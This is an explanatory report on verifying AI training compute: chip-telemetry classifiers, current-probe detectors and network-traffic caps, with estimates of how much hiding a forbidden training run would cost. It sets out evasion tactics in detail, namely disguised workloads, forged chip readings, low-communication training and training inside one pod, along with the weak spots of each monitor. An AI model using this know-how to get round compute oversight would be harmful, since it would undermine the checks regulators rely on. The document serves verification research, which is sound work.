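# Non-economically motivated actors and the limits of cost-based verification of AI training compute

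## What compute verification checks, and why cost matters to it

Compute verification methods check how people use the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). They are meant to let an outside party, such as a regulator or a rival government, tell whether whoever controls the chips is following a rule. Proposals range from site visits and power meters to functions inside the chips, and many exist only on paper or as prototypes. Several of these checks are meant to deter people from secretly training a forbidden model by making it slow or expensive, but they do not prevent it.

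That expectation is reasonable for a company that trains models to earn money, but less obviously so for non-economically motivated actors, meaning people, groups or states that want a model to cause harm or gain power rather than to make money. It is an open question how far cost-based verification can restrain them.

### Training, inference and chips

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. The model makes predictions on a batch of data, an algorithm adjusts each parameter to improve the predictions, and the cycle repeats thousands or millions of times. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts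 every process of this kind as training, including the later fine-tuning of a finished model. Inference is the use of the model afterwards, such as to answer a question or write a program, and does not change the parameters.

Training compute is usually measured as the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures the speed of a chip. An H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip commonly used as a yardstick, has a rated speed of about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At that speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take a single H100 32 years. At half the rated speed, the utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume when they price training runs, it would take 64 years.

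Developers get around this by using many chips at once. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and detailed design for monitoring training, describes large runs as using hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. These chips need fast links to one another as well as raw speed. Each handles a share of the data or a piece of the model, and they must pool their results before the next update begins, so slow links leave fast chips idle. Gaming graphics cards have weaker links, which is a large part of why nobody trains the biggest models on them.

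Inference needs far less traffic between chips than training does. Shavit points out that anyone who holds a trained model can copy its weights without leaving a trace and run them on consumer hardware. Training is therefore the last point at which a dangerous model depends on a large, conspicuous installation, so most verification proposals focus on it. This focus leaves gaps, because Shavit's design does not cover small training runs or modest fine-tuning of a large model that someone else has trained, and Shavit accepts that both can do serious harm.

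### Why rules count operations

AI development also needs data and algorithms, but these are hard to police because they are information, which anyone can copy. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that chips are easier to control because they are physical objects. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that chips can be counted, that large clusters are hard to hide, and that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips.

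Training compute is also a rough guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, calls it a useful proxy because models trained with more compute tend to score better on benchmarks. European legislators more cautiously call it one of several relevant approximations of capability in a recital to the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Compute is an especially practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

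Lawmakers have therefore written rules as compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which classifies it as a model with systemic risk and gives its provider extra duties. The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, keeps that figure and lets the European Commission change it as technology advances. California's threshold is ten times higher. Its statute, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer. New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, has the same threshold as California's, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

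These laws attach duties to large training runs, such as publishing safety information and reporting serious incidents, but none of them bans a run for its size. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. Models above the proposed limit are already common. For example, Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

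The table translates each threshold into hardware. Its last column follows from the H100's rated speed, with every chip running at half of it.

| Training compute | Where the threshold appears | What applies above it | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Prior approval and monitoring | 3 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Ban | 260 |
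| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, extra duties | 2,600 |
| 10^26 FLOP | California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Disclosure and incident reporting | 26,000 |

A verifier enforcing the proposed ban faces a much harder search, because a training run at the ban's threshold would fit in one room, while a run at the American threshold would fill a large data centre.

Thresholds also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the operations needed to reach a given level of capability about threefold each year. A fixed threshold therefore permits more capable models every year, and their proposed treaty would restrict research on algorithms partly to slow this down. Chips also get cheaper, so more developers exceed the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between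 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

### Verifiers, operators and customers

A threshold alone relies on developers to report their totals honestly. California's legislature seems to have recognized this problem, because it requires the state's Department of Technology, in its yearly review of the definitions, to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations.

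The verifier checks the compliance of the operator, the party that owns or runs the chips. Shavit and others call the operator the "Prover" because it has to prove its compliance. The verifier may be a government and the operator a company on its territory. Two states may also each take both roles, inspecting the other's data centres and opening their own to inspection.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's work into two jobs. The verifier must confirm that the operator has accurately declared how it uses its chips, and that there are no undeclared uses, either inside known data centres or on chips the verifier hasn't been told about. The paper covers only activity that takes thousands of chips for several months, so a run at the scale of the proposed 10^24 ban could be too small to fall within its scope.

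Many developers don't own a large cluster and rent time on someone else's. The customer chooses the code, but the operator controls the building, the cables and the chips' firmware, knows who is paying, and can cut them off. An honest operator can therefore be a useful source of help to a verifier. In a scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer would notify its government before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notification before granting access. If the operator is the one breaking the rule, the verifier needs evidence that the operator cannot forge, which is a far harder technical problem.

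Verification designs also rely on an assumption about motive. Shavit models the operator as a "covert adversary", one that may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. That describes a company with a reputation and a licence to lose, and probably most governments. It is a worse description of a group preparing an attack, which has to stay hidden until its model is finished and may not care much who finds out later.

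### Revealing, slowing and preventing

Some checks reveal forbidden training. In Shavit's design, each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the operator has to produce training records that account for what they find. Inspectors would very probably discover a large illegal run from the past few months, but the model might already exist by then, and the deterrent is whatever punishment follows.

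Other checks make violations slow or expensive. Scher and colleagues would outlaw any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Smaller clusters would stay unmonitored, and someone could start an illegal run on one, but Scher and colleagues rely on such a run being "infeasibly slow". At half their rated speed, 16 H100s need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. No AI company could accept that delay, since its model would be obsolete by the time training finished. But an actor with no commercial motive might be willing to wait four years, and $500,000 is not a large sum.

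A third kind of check would make the violation impossible, at least on the chips it covers. For example, a chip could be designed not to run without a valid permission. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that only some verification technologies could prevent violations. Baker and colleagues are wary of mechanisms that can also be used for enforcement, because whoever controls them can abuse them. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any use.

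Cost-based verification uses checks that leave forbidden training possible but make hiding it slow or expensive. In practice, many checks meant to reveal violations also work this way, because an operator who knows what a monitor looks for can disguise the work, but doing so uses up chip time. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a 2026 essay, sets the standard that evasion should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. A monitor can meet the second condition without catching anyone if staying hidden leaves the evader with too little useful computing.

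The cost multiplier measures the penalty for hiding a training run. It is the number of chip-hours the hidden run needs divided by the number the same run would need if done openly. Suppose an open run takes 1,000 chips for 90 days. With a multiplier of ten, the hidden version takes 10,000 chips for the same 90 days, or 1,000 chips for about two and a half years. The evader can spend more money on chips, take longer, or do some of both.

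### The claim that some actors can pay and wait

In July 2026, a post on the online forum LessWrong questioned whether such a penalty deters the people who matter most. It was a response to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), which presents a classifier that recognises training from a chip's routine readings. The post argued that two states that distrust each other will accept only a detector that both can inspect. Evaders will then know exactly how it works, so it must rely on physical traces of training that are costly to fake rather than on secrecy.

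The author expects this cost to be ruinous for profit-seeking evaders at the scale of the largest models. It would not deter people preparing catastrophic misuse in the same way, because "they can pay and they can wait". The author thinks that only location verification, registries of chip identities and kill switches may work against them.

The post presents this last step as a feeling, without a worked argument, though its author asks for a robust measure of the penalty. Baker and colleagues make the related remark that malicious actors may have little concern for unenforced rules. That is plausible, but needing ten times as many chips constrains an actor whether or not they respect the law.

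So the claim depends on more than motive. An actor who does not care about profit still has a budget, and still has to obtain chips and run them unnoticed. The claim holds only if such actors can absorb the penalty and the three remaining measures do more than raise costs. A location check that an actor can defeat with enough money and patience only raises costs. The following sections supply the argument that the post leaves out, and test it.

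## How chip monitoring makes hidden training expensive

The chip time needed to disguise training depends on how well the monitor recognises it. The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari published in June 2026 recognises training using only readings that Nvidia's chips already provide.

### From readings to a verdict

Software on the host computer can check a chip's condition through NVML, Nvidia's management library. The monitor uses it to collect nine values once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data traffic into and out of the chip. Collecting them does not measurably slow the chip. None of them contains the customer's code, data or model weights, so the customer can accept the monitor without exposing its secrets.

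A single reading is not much use, so the software cuts the stream into windows of 5 to 60 seconds and computes 166 statistics for each, such as the average power, how much the power fluctuates, and whether it rises and falls in a regular cycle. These statistics go into a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees (400 here), each trained on a different random sample of labelled examples.

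The classifier works in two steps. One forest separates AI work from everything else, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. If the work is AI, a second forest separates training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari removed the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed from this second step, leaving mainly features that describe rhythm and shape. Otherwise the classifier might have learned the levels typical of particular chips and models, and an evader could have escaped detection by imitating them.

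The result is a probability, and the verifier chooses the cut-off. A regulator searching for covert training would set it low and accept false alarms, while a cloud company would set it higher to avoid accusing paying customers.

### The physical trace of training

Inference sends data through a model in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about three times as much computation as inference for each token (a word or part of a word), and energy use rises roughly in proportion. Rahman and Tajdari regard this as the constraint that no disguise can remove. An operator can change when the energy is used, or train less, but cannot train the model without the backward pass.

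The factor of three alone does not identify training, because a power meter measures energy, not tokens, and a chip serving many users can draw as much power as one that is training. Rahman and Tajdari also tried a shortcut, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic, but 101 of 286 non-training set-ups fell within the range typical of training.

Total energy use is weak evidence even of how much work a chip has done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, and found that the energy used per operation varied about 25-fold with the number format and the data. In the worst case, a verifier who had a power meter and had confirmed the number format of the declared work could not rule out hidden work equal to at least 41% of the machine's capacity. The upper bound was 116%, which exceeds full capacity because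 hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. Further checks and assumptions lower the bound to 5.9%, but they depend on a trustworthy reading of the chip's clock speed, which no verifier can yet obtain.

The rhythm of training is more distinctive than its total energy use. Training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and parameter update. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip and found the parameter update the easiest part of the cycle to recognise. Memory speed probably limits this phase, so the chip draws less power during it.

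When a large cluster is training, the power draw of the whole installation also dips about once a second, as the chips pause to pool their results. Inference is less regular because the mix of user requests keeps changing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for the training cycle. In simulated data, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows.

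### Results against disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier on 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 chip-hours, on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to the B200 data-centre chip. It was right 98.2% of the time, detecting 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the other work. If the errors fell evenly across 30-second windows, a chip doing no training would be falsely flagged 88 times a day, so a verifier would have to look for persistent patterns instead of acting on a single flag.

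In 421 of the runs, the researchers tried to fool their own classifier. Over five rounds, they invented disguises and retrained the classifier on them, ending with 20 families of disguised workloads. The most informative test withheld one family at a time from training and then checked whether the classifier could detect it, since a real evader will presumably use a new disguise.

| Disguised training, type withheld from the classifier | Families | Detection rate |
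|---|---|---|
| Spread over several chips | 4 | 99.6% or more |
| On one chip, designed without knowledge of the classifier | 14 | 94% on average |
| Designed with knowledge of the classifier | 2 | 87% and 43% |

The 43% case was a light form of fine-tuning, which is much less work than training a model from scratch. Once the classifier had trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time.

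The multi-chip result matters most for large models, but Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight chips at once, and a training run of 10^24 FLOP needs hundreds. They expect larger clusters to remain distinctive because the chips have to communicate so much, which is plausible but untested.

### When the evader knows the classifier

Rahman and Tajdari describe the round in which the evader could inspect the classifier as "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. The July 2026 post treats such access as the normal case, since rival states would insist on inspecting the classifier. On that view, verification plans should assume the lowest detection rates.

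The post seems right about treaties, and Kimpson and colleagues also assume in their data-centre study that the operator knows the detector, its settings and its alarm threshold. Even a 43% detection rate may be too optimistic for an open detector, because it is the rate for a classifier that Rahman and Tajdari had retrained after the evader studied the previous version. Detection fell as low as 6% against the version the evader had studied. A treaty that disclosed every update would be closer to this second case.

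A cloud company monitoring its customers has an advantage over a treaty verifier because it can keep its classifier private and change it without notice. A small group renting chips would therefore probably face a secret classifier, while a state running its own data centres under a treaty would face one it had helped to approve.

### Readings that the operator cannot forge

Every result based on the chip's own readings assumes that the readings are genuine. That assumption is reasonable when the suspect is a cloud customer, because the cloud company controls the host computer. But an operator hiding its own training controls the software that passes on the readings and could replace them with readings from a permitted job, so a better classifier would not help.

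Rahman and Tajdari therefore list three guarantees that the hardware must provide. The monitor must get its readings by a route that the operator cannot tamper with. The chip must sign those readings with a key built into the hardware and protect against the replay of old ones. The monitoring program must start securely, so nobody can swap it for a version that labels everything as inference.

Current chips do not provide all this. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) reports that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters, and that even the H100 has no tamper-evident record of its use. Some of the parts do exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design with keys fused into the chip at manufacture, a start-up process that checks for signed firmware, and signed reports on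 the chip's state. According to the paper, such technology is suited to limited checks on single chips but not yet to full frontier training runs.

Monfared and colleagues try to do without trusted hardware. Their verifier sends the chip computing tasks and times the answers, since a chip that is busy with something else responds more slowly. The delay roughly indicates how busy the chip is, but it does not identify the other work.

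Rahman has since turned to independent sensors. According to a project description on Manifund, a site where researchers raise money, an evader could exploit weaknesses in Nvidia's software or the operating system to insert false readings. The project will add a thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors, among other instruments.

### Measuring from outside the chip

The verifier's own sensor avoids the forgery problem because its signal never passes through the operator's software. But the verifier needs physical access to the machines and a way to prevent tampering with the sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on AI models it had not been trained on.

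Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe with a different kind of detector. The operator first declares what the chip will do, and the verifier records the chip's current during that work. The verifier then fits a statistical model to the recordings, and the model flags anything that departs from their pattern. Building this detector requires no examples of training or disguised training.

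In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also hid 188 short episodes of training among declared inference, and the detector caught them all, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate on a busy chip is uncertain. Kimpson puts the upper bound at about six an hour.

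The method depends on an honest and complete recording of the declared work. If the recording leaves something out, the monitor usually raises so many alarms that an inspector would soon notice. For example, when the recording contained no idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip later sat idle.

A corrupted recording is more dangerous. If the operator trains while the verifier is recording, the monitor can end up classifying training as normal, and the verifier gets no warning because declared work sets off no alarms. In one test, training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, and detection of the best-hidden run fell from 100% to zero. The same monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with an ordinary training run would have concluded that it worked. Kimpson recommends that verifiers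 witness the recording, spread it over several days, and test the monitor with training that closely resembles permitted work.

The 99.9% figure doesn't show that this detector would have solved Rahman and Tajdari's 43% case. Kimpson did not adapt the disguises to the detector, and did not include the type that had most reduced detection in earlier studies. The experiment also used one small model on one chip. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Ordinary non-AI work triggered alarms too, so somebody would have to investigate each one.

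### The price of hiding

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that, with the three hardware guarantees in place, the evader faces a trade-off whose economics are "unviable at frontier scale". They did not measure the penalty, but their suggestions for future work include measuring how much performance an evader with knowledge of the classifier would lose.

The simplest case is easy to work out. Suppose a training run needs H chip-hours when done openly. To stay hidden, the operator spends only a share q of each chip's time on training and the rest on something else. Each chip-hour then contains q hours of training, so the run takes H/q chip-hours, and the cost multiplier is

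(H/q) / H = 1/q.

At a share of 5%, the multiplier is 20. The table applies the formula to a run of 10^24 FLOP on H100s at half their rated speed.

| Share of chip time spent training | Cost multiplier | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Time needed with 260 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (open) | 1 | 260 | 90 days |
| 50% | 2 | 520 | 6 months |
| 20% | 5 | 1,300 | 15 months |
| 5% | 20 | 5,200 | 4.9 years |
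| 1% | 100 | 26,000 | 25 years |

The 5% is only an illustration, because nobody has shown which share would be low enough to escape notice. The formula also assumes that hidden training is as efficient as open training while it runs. If the disguise means the model needs a fraction d more computation to reach the same quality, the multiplier becomes (1 + d)/q.

Two of the studies with outside sensors did measure a penalty. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their four disguises reduced training speed by 28.1% to 69.3%, so training took about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. In the data-centre study by Kimpson and colleagues, the model needed 93% to 267% more computation to learn as much under the most effective disguises, or about 1.9 to 3.7 times the usual amount, although the chips ran no slower. Both studies ran small experiments on single chips, and the penalty may be different for a frontier model.

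These multipliers are far below 20, but most of the disguises behind them failed. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught three of their four disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it had not trained on the disguise it was tested on. It caught the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, and adding a rule to detect the parameter update raised that to at least 98%.

The data-centre study comes closest to estimating the cost of hiding training successfully. Its best disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but a real run lasts for weeks, so a verifier can combine weak evidence from many windows. After a simulated day, the detector had caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Nearly all of the 13% that escaped would never have triggered the same test, however long it ran. In this simulation, an operator who accepted a multiplier of about two therefore had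 roughly a one-in-eight chance of staying hidden, which may be enough for some actors.

The multiplier counts chip-hours, so the financial loss can be smaller than it implies. If the other 95% of the chips' time goes to paid inference, the revenue covers much of the cost. A company with a large inference business could therefore hide training more cheaply than a group with no customers.

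## How network limits make hidden training expensive

Limiting how fast chips can exchange data over the network hampers training even if nobody detects it, whereas a telemetry monitor has to detect training before anyone can act on it. The operator can still train, but the chips cannot work well together, so most of them sit idle. A verifier could set the limit as an alarm level or as a hard cap that the equipment enforces.

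### Why training needs more traffic than inference

Data parallelism is a common way to train a model on many chips. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, and at the end of each step the groups average their gradients, which are lists of proposed corrections with one number for each parameter. Each group therefore sends and receives about as much data as the model contains, and does so thousands of times during training.

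Copies of a model that serve users have nothing to average with each other. Each request goes to one group of chips, which returns an answer, and each token of text takes only about two bytes.

Scher and Thiergart calculated the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. Its gradients take up about 810 gigabytes (GB), and a training step took about 6.2 seconds, so a pod of 128 H100s would have to send 131 GB per second and receive as much. The same pod would receive about 85 kilobytes (kB) per second when serving users, so training needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic.

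Developers can also use pipeline parallelism, which splits one model across several groups of chips, with the first layers on one group and the next layers on another. The groups exchange activations, the intermediate results for each token, which are smaller than a full set of gradients. Scher and Thiergart put this traffic at a thousand or more times that of inference. That gap is still wide but leaves much less room for error in setting a cap.

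### From Fixed Set to capped cables

In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed limiting the links between chips, an approach they called Fixed Set. The idea came out of work on US export controls. The paper's full title, given in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, refers to technical solutions that would exempt some advanced chips from those controls.

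*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller description of this design. Each chip belongs to a pre-set pod and has permission to connect only with other chips in that pod. Links inside the pod are fast, and links to the outside are very slow. The chips check for altered firmware or added chips and stop working if they find any. Repairs are awkward because chips in large clusters fail regularly, and a pod that rejects unknown chips will also reject a spare.

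O'Gara and colleagues also describe a more flexible version, in which each chip has a cryptographic identity and a cap on how many other chips it may exchange data with. A regulator can raise or lower the cap. In both versions, a few compromised chips might be able to carry data between pods for all the others, so tampering could cost much less than if an evader had to defeat the mechanism on every chip.

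The US government's 2022 export rules used interconnect speed as one test of whether a chip needed a licence, but regulators dropped the test in 2023 because companies could game it too easily, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. That test applied to the specifications of individual chips, whereas Fixed Set restricts how chips are connected in use.

Scher and Thiergart propose moving the limit from the chip to the networking equipment, so that it could apply to chips already in use. A physical switch on each pod's connection would allow either normal speed, around 50 GB per second, or only 125 kB per second. Inspectors and security cameras would confirm the switch's position. The inspectors would need access to the building, but not to the code, data or weights. Scher and Thiergart also suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, in case someone has hidden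 a transmitter inside.

The slow setting is enough for text, but loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod at that speed would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours.

They do not expect the cap to make large training runs impossible. They chose it to make training take about 100 times as long, even for an evader using low-communication training. In this family of methods, each pod trains alone for many steps and then shares a compressed update. Published experiments suggested two separate savings of about a hundredfold each, which together would cut the necessary traffic from 131 GB to 13.1 megabytes (MB) per second. When the network is the bottleneck, the penalty is roughly a simple ratio:

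cost multiplier ≈ traffic that training needs / traffic that the cap allows.

Dividing 13.1 MB by 0.125 MB gives a multiplier of about 105. Without low-communication methods, the same cap would give a multiplier of about a million, so these methods have already removed most of the margin. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the estimate is rough. The experiments used much smaller models, and nobody had shown that the two savings could be fully combined.

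### A prototype on four chips

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea on two servers, each with two A100 chips, joined by an ordinary Ethernet link. A small program on each server reported that server's network traffic every 15 seconds.

In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's main comparison, training sent an average of about 1 GB per second between the servers, while inference sent about 10 kB per second, 100,000 times less. Other training runs reached 2 to 3 GB per second. They also served models that generate images and video, to check whether these needed as much traffic as training. Image generation peaked at about 700 kB per second. Video generation needed less because the chips spend so long computing each clip.

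The proposed limit is 1 MB per second, and all of this inference stayed within it once the models were loaded. Loading a model briefly exceeds the limit, so the verifier would have to allow for that. The monitor can also miss short bursts between readings, so a second alarm responds to the total traffic over an hour.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tried to evade their own monitor with low-communication training, which cut total traffic between the servers from more than 10 terabytes (TB) to about 100 GB. But the monitor still detected the run easily, because the servers had to exchange updates occasionally and each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 MB per second, thousands of times the usual inference traffic.

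A hard cap would have been less decisive. A cap of 1 MB per second would slow ordinary training that needs 2 GB per second by a factor of about 2,000. The low-communication run moved about a hundredth as much data, so the same cap would have slowed it only about twentyfold, well short of the 100-fold slowdown that Sarbakysh and Moskvin give as an example of a prohibitive one.

The limit of 1 MB per second may also be too tight for a commercial data centre. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 modern chips serving DeepSeek-R1 would need about 1.4 MB per second. Training that model would need around 100 GB per second by the same rough method, so a verifier could raise the limit considerably and still distinguish training from serving. But the experiment used small models, and commercial systems divide their work among chips in more complicated ways.

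Its readings, like chip telemetry, pass through the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable". They recommend it only as a confidence-building measure within one country until someone builds a more secure version. A cap built into separate equipment would not depend on the operator's reports, and they mention that another group, Amodo, has built a prototype using dedicated network processors.

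### Pods, capped uplinks and random routing

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* presents a more elaborate design with a much larger estimated penalty. Lucid sells verification technology, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The design is untested, and an AI research tool produced the appendix that estimates its costs.

The operator would first divide its chips into pods just large enough to serve the largest permitted model. In Lucid's example, a pod is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips with 13.5 TB of fast memory. The model has 6 trillion parameters, which is Lucid's guess at the size of a current frontier model. A device on each pod's external connection, or uplink, would then cap traffic at 125 MB per second in each direction, averaged over a minute. This cap is 1,000 times as high as Scher and Thiergart's. Lucid wants it to be high enough that ordinary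 customers never notice it, and estimates that a pod handling mostly images could take in 30 to 60 MB per second.

The third component is a router that sends each incoming request to a random pod. Pods cannot contact one another directly. This makes little difference to users, who don't care which pod answers, but it seriously hinders training a model across several pods.

Suppose an operator secretly tries to train a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the frontier size. Training takes more memory than inference because the chips must store gradients and other working data as well as the weights. By Lucid's estimate, the model needs 480 TB, which would fill the fast memory of about 36 pods. Each pod would hold one piece of the model and have to pass its results to a pod holding the next piece. But the router sends results to a random pod, and only one pod in 36 holds the right piece,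 so each successful delivery uses the network capacity of 36 deliveries on average. If the operator also uses the pods' slower memory, the odds improve to one in 16.

Together with the capped uplinks, this gives a cost multiplier of at least 350. Lucid estimates that the true figure is probably between 1,000 and 10,000. The training run it considers would take 69 million chip-hours if done openly. Hiding the run at a multiplier of about 370 would raise that to 26 billion chip-hours, which would occupy 720,000 chips for about four years and cost $50 billion to $100 billion.

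The appendix's headline claim is a more modest multiplier of 100 or more. The appendix puts the multiplier at about 140 if two unproven improvements in training both succeed. It also assumes that an auditor decides which pods share a router and regularly reshuffles them. If the operator decided which pods share a router, the multiplier could fall to about 25. On the other hand, the appendix ignores many practical difficulties an evader would face, such as hardware failures and idle time. The estimate is so sensitive to its assumptions that it justifies building and attacking the design, which Lucid plans to do, but not yet relying on any of the figures.

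Inference stays usable under these limits, with some drawbacks for the operator. A pod could no longer browse the web or run code for an AI agent, so a separate system would have to do this and send the results back in a new request. That request might reach a different pod, so it would have to include the whole conversation. Staff could also no longer debug or experiment freely inside a pod.

Lucid presents the design as a first step towards a fuller system in which devices copy the network traffic and a separate cluster reruns samples of the work to check it. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya prefers the fuller system because separating training from inference is not enough to detect, for example, an operator using an approved model for a forbidden purpose.

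### Why the multiplier is not fixed

The estimates are hard to compare because each assumes a different cap and a different model.

| Proposal | Pod | Traffic cap | Cost multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 125 kB/s | About 100, for low-communication training of a 405-billion-parameter model | Calculation |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 A100s | 1 MB/s | About 20, for low-communication training of an 8-billion-parameter model | Derived from measured traffic |
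| Lucid | 72 GB200s | 125 MB/s | At least 350, for a 60-trillion-parameter model | AI-generated calculation |

The loosest cap has the highest multiplier because Lucid assumes a far larger model and adds random routing.

Raising a cap reduces the penalty by the same factor, because the allowed traffic is the denominator of the ratio. If Lucid's cap rose tenfold, to 1.25 GB per second, its multiplier would fall from 350 to 35. Operators would have reasons to ask for a higher cap, since new services may need more data and faster chips handle more requests.

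The verifier cannot tighten the cap indefinitely either, because inference has to fit under it. The largest possible multiplier is therefore the traffic training needs divided by the traffic inference needs. In Scher and Thiergart's example, that is 13.1 MB divided by 85 kB, or about 150. Any method that reduces training traffic lowers this maximum, whatever cap the verifier chooses.

The size of the target model affects the penalty through memory. In Lucid's design, the penalty from random routing is roughly

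memory needed to train the model / memory in one pod.

For a model ten times the frontier size, this is 480 TB divided by 13.5 TB, or about 36. For a model twice the frontier size, it is 96 TB divided by 13.5 TB, or about 7. The smaller model also has fewer pieces, so its data crosses fewer boundaries between pods, which reduces the penalty further. If the whole model fits in one pod, no data has to cross between pods and the multiplier is 1.

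### Training inside one pod

That last case is the central weakness of network limits. Under Lucid's assumptions, one pod has enough fast memory to train a model of about 1.7 trillion parameters, more than twice the size of DeepSeek-R1. Training inside one pod is slower than training on a large cluster, but it takes no extra chip-hours.

How much this matters depends on the threshold the verifier wants to enforce. The table shows how long one pod would take to reach each threshold. It uses Lucid's assumption for the speed of its rack and half the rated speed for the H100s.

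| Training compute | One pod of 128 H100s | One of Lucid's 72-chip racks |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 6 months | 40 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 5 years | 13 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 50 years | 11 years |

Network limits therefore look useful against secret training at the scale the American laws cover, because a run that large would take decades or a great many pods. They are nearly useless for enforcing the ban at 10^24 FLOP in the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. Smaller pods would help, but a data centre split into pods of 16 H100s, the treaty's limit for unmonitored clusters, would struggle to serve a frontier model.

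Fine-tuning also largely avoids the penalty. Some methods change only a small fraction of a finished model's parameters, so the chips have little to exchange even when the work spans several pods. Much reinforcement learning avoids it because most of the computation is inference, which the cap is designed to allow. The model generates many answers, and training then makes the better ones more likely. Lucid does not claim to stop fine-tuning or reinforcement learning inside a pod, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether their limit would work against such methods. Scher and Thiergart foresee the same problem if developers come to spend most of their computing power on generating training data.

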